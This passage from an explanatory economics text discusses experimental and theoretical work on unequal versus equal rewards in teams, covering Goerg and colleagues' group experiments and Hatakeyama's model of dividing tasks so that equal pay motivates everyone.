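Even the member with the lowest reward worked more often than people with equal rewards. Six of the 12 groups with unequal rewards worked fully in every round, compared with 3 of the 11 groups with equal ones. The difference seems to come from what members expected. Of those with unequal rewards, 83% thought both of the others would work, compared with 62% of those with equal rewards.

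The evidence is only suggestive because there were so few groups. If the rewards made no difference, a gap this large in average effort would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. The gap in the first round was smaller and could easily have been chance.

Goerg and colleagues also tested unequal rewards on work where each extra worker added less than the one before. The group produced 20, 55, 80 or 100 units when zero, one, two or three members worked. The member who earns 3 Taler per unit is now predicted to shirk, because the third worker adds only 20 units, worth 60 Taler to that member. Members with the lowest reward worked in 22.2% of decisions, compared with 65.3% for the groups as a whole. Unequal rewards are therefore useful only when members' work is complementary.

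Resentment had surprisingly little effect. Goerg and colleagues calculated that even a mild dislike of earning less than others could have made it reasonable for everyone to shirk. When all three worked, the member with 3 Taler earned 210 after costs and the member with 5 earned 410. But the participants were strangers who met once and knew that a random draw had set their rewards. Unequal raises did lower output in the field experiment by Bogliacino, Grimalda and Pipke.

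The low-paid member might even prefer the unequal rewards. With equal rewards, each member earns 310 if all work and 80 if all shirk. If these are the only possible outcomes, the certain 210 from unequal rewards is better on average whenever the chance that everyone works is below about 57%. One worker alone still added 20 units in the experiment, so the results are only weak evidence of how people would behave in a team that needs all its members.

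### Changing how the work is divided

Winter treated the organisation of the work as fixed. Hatakeyama (2025), in *Incentives and discrimination*, lets the owner choose the organisation too, and finds that the cheapest scheme then pays identical workers equally.

In one example, two consultants have to prepare an analysis and a report, and the project's chance of success equals the completed percentage of whichever task is less complete. If Alice does the analysis and Bob does the report, the project fails unless both work. If each does half of both tasks, it succeeds with probability 0.5 when only one works. Each worker then adds 0.5 to the probability of success whether or not the other works. If working costs each of them c, a reward of just over 2c each, paid if the project succeeds, is therefore enough to make both work, even if each expects the other not to.

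Hatakeyama proves that in the best arrangement for n workers, each worker raises the chance of success by 1/n and gets a reward of nc, where c is the worker's cost. For three workers with a cost of 10 each, the rewards are 30 each, or 90 in total. The three other arrangements he compares need totals of 180, 200 and 225, and each rewards the workers unequally.

This result assumes that the owner can organise the work in almost any way. Two consultants can share an analysis, but a surgeon and a nurse cannot each do half of the other's job. Hatakeyama acknowledges that some owners have fewer options or must pay to reorganise the work, and places these cases between Winter's model and his own.

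Dividing the work this way also has a drawback for partners who share the payoff. Suppose Alice and Bob split 100 equally if the project succeeds, and working costs each of them 30. If each does a separate task, a person who shirks while the other works loses 50 to save 30, so we can expect both to work if they trust each other. If each does half of both tasks, a person who shirks while the other works loses only 25 on average to save 30, so both will shirk, even though each would gain 20 if both worked. Separate tasks are better for partners who have high costs and trust each other, while shared tasks are better for partners who have low costs and are unsure of each other.
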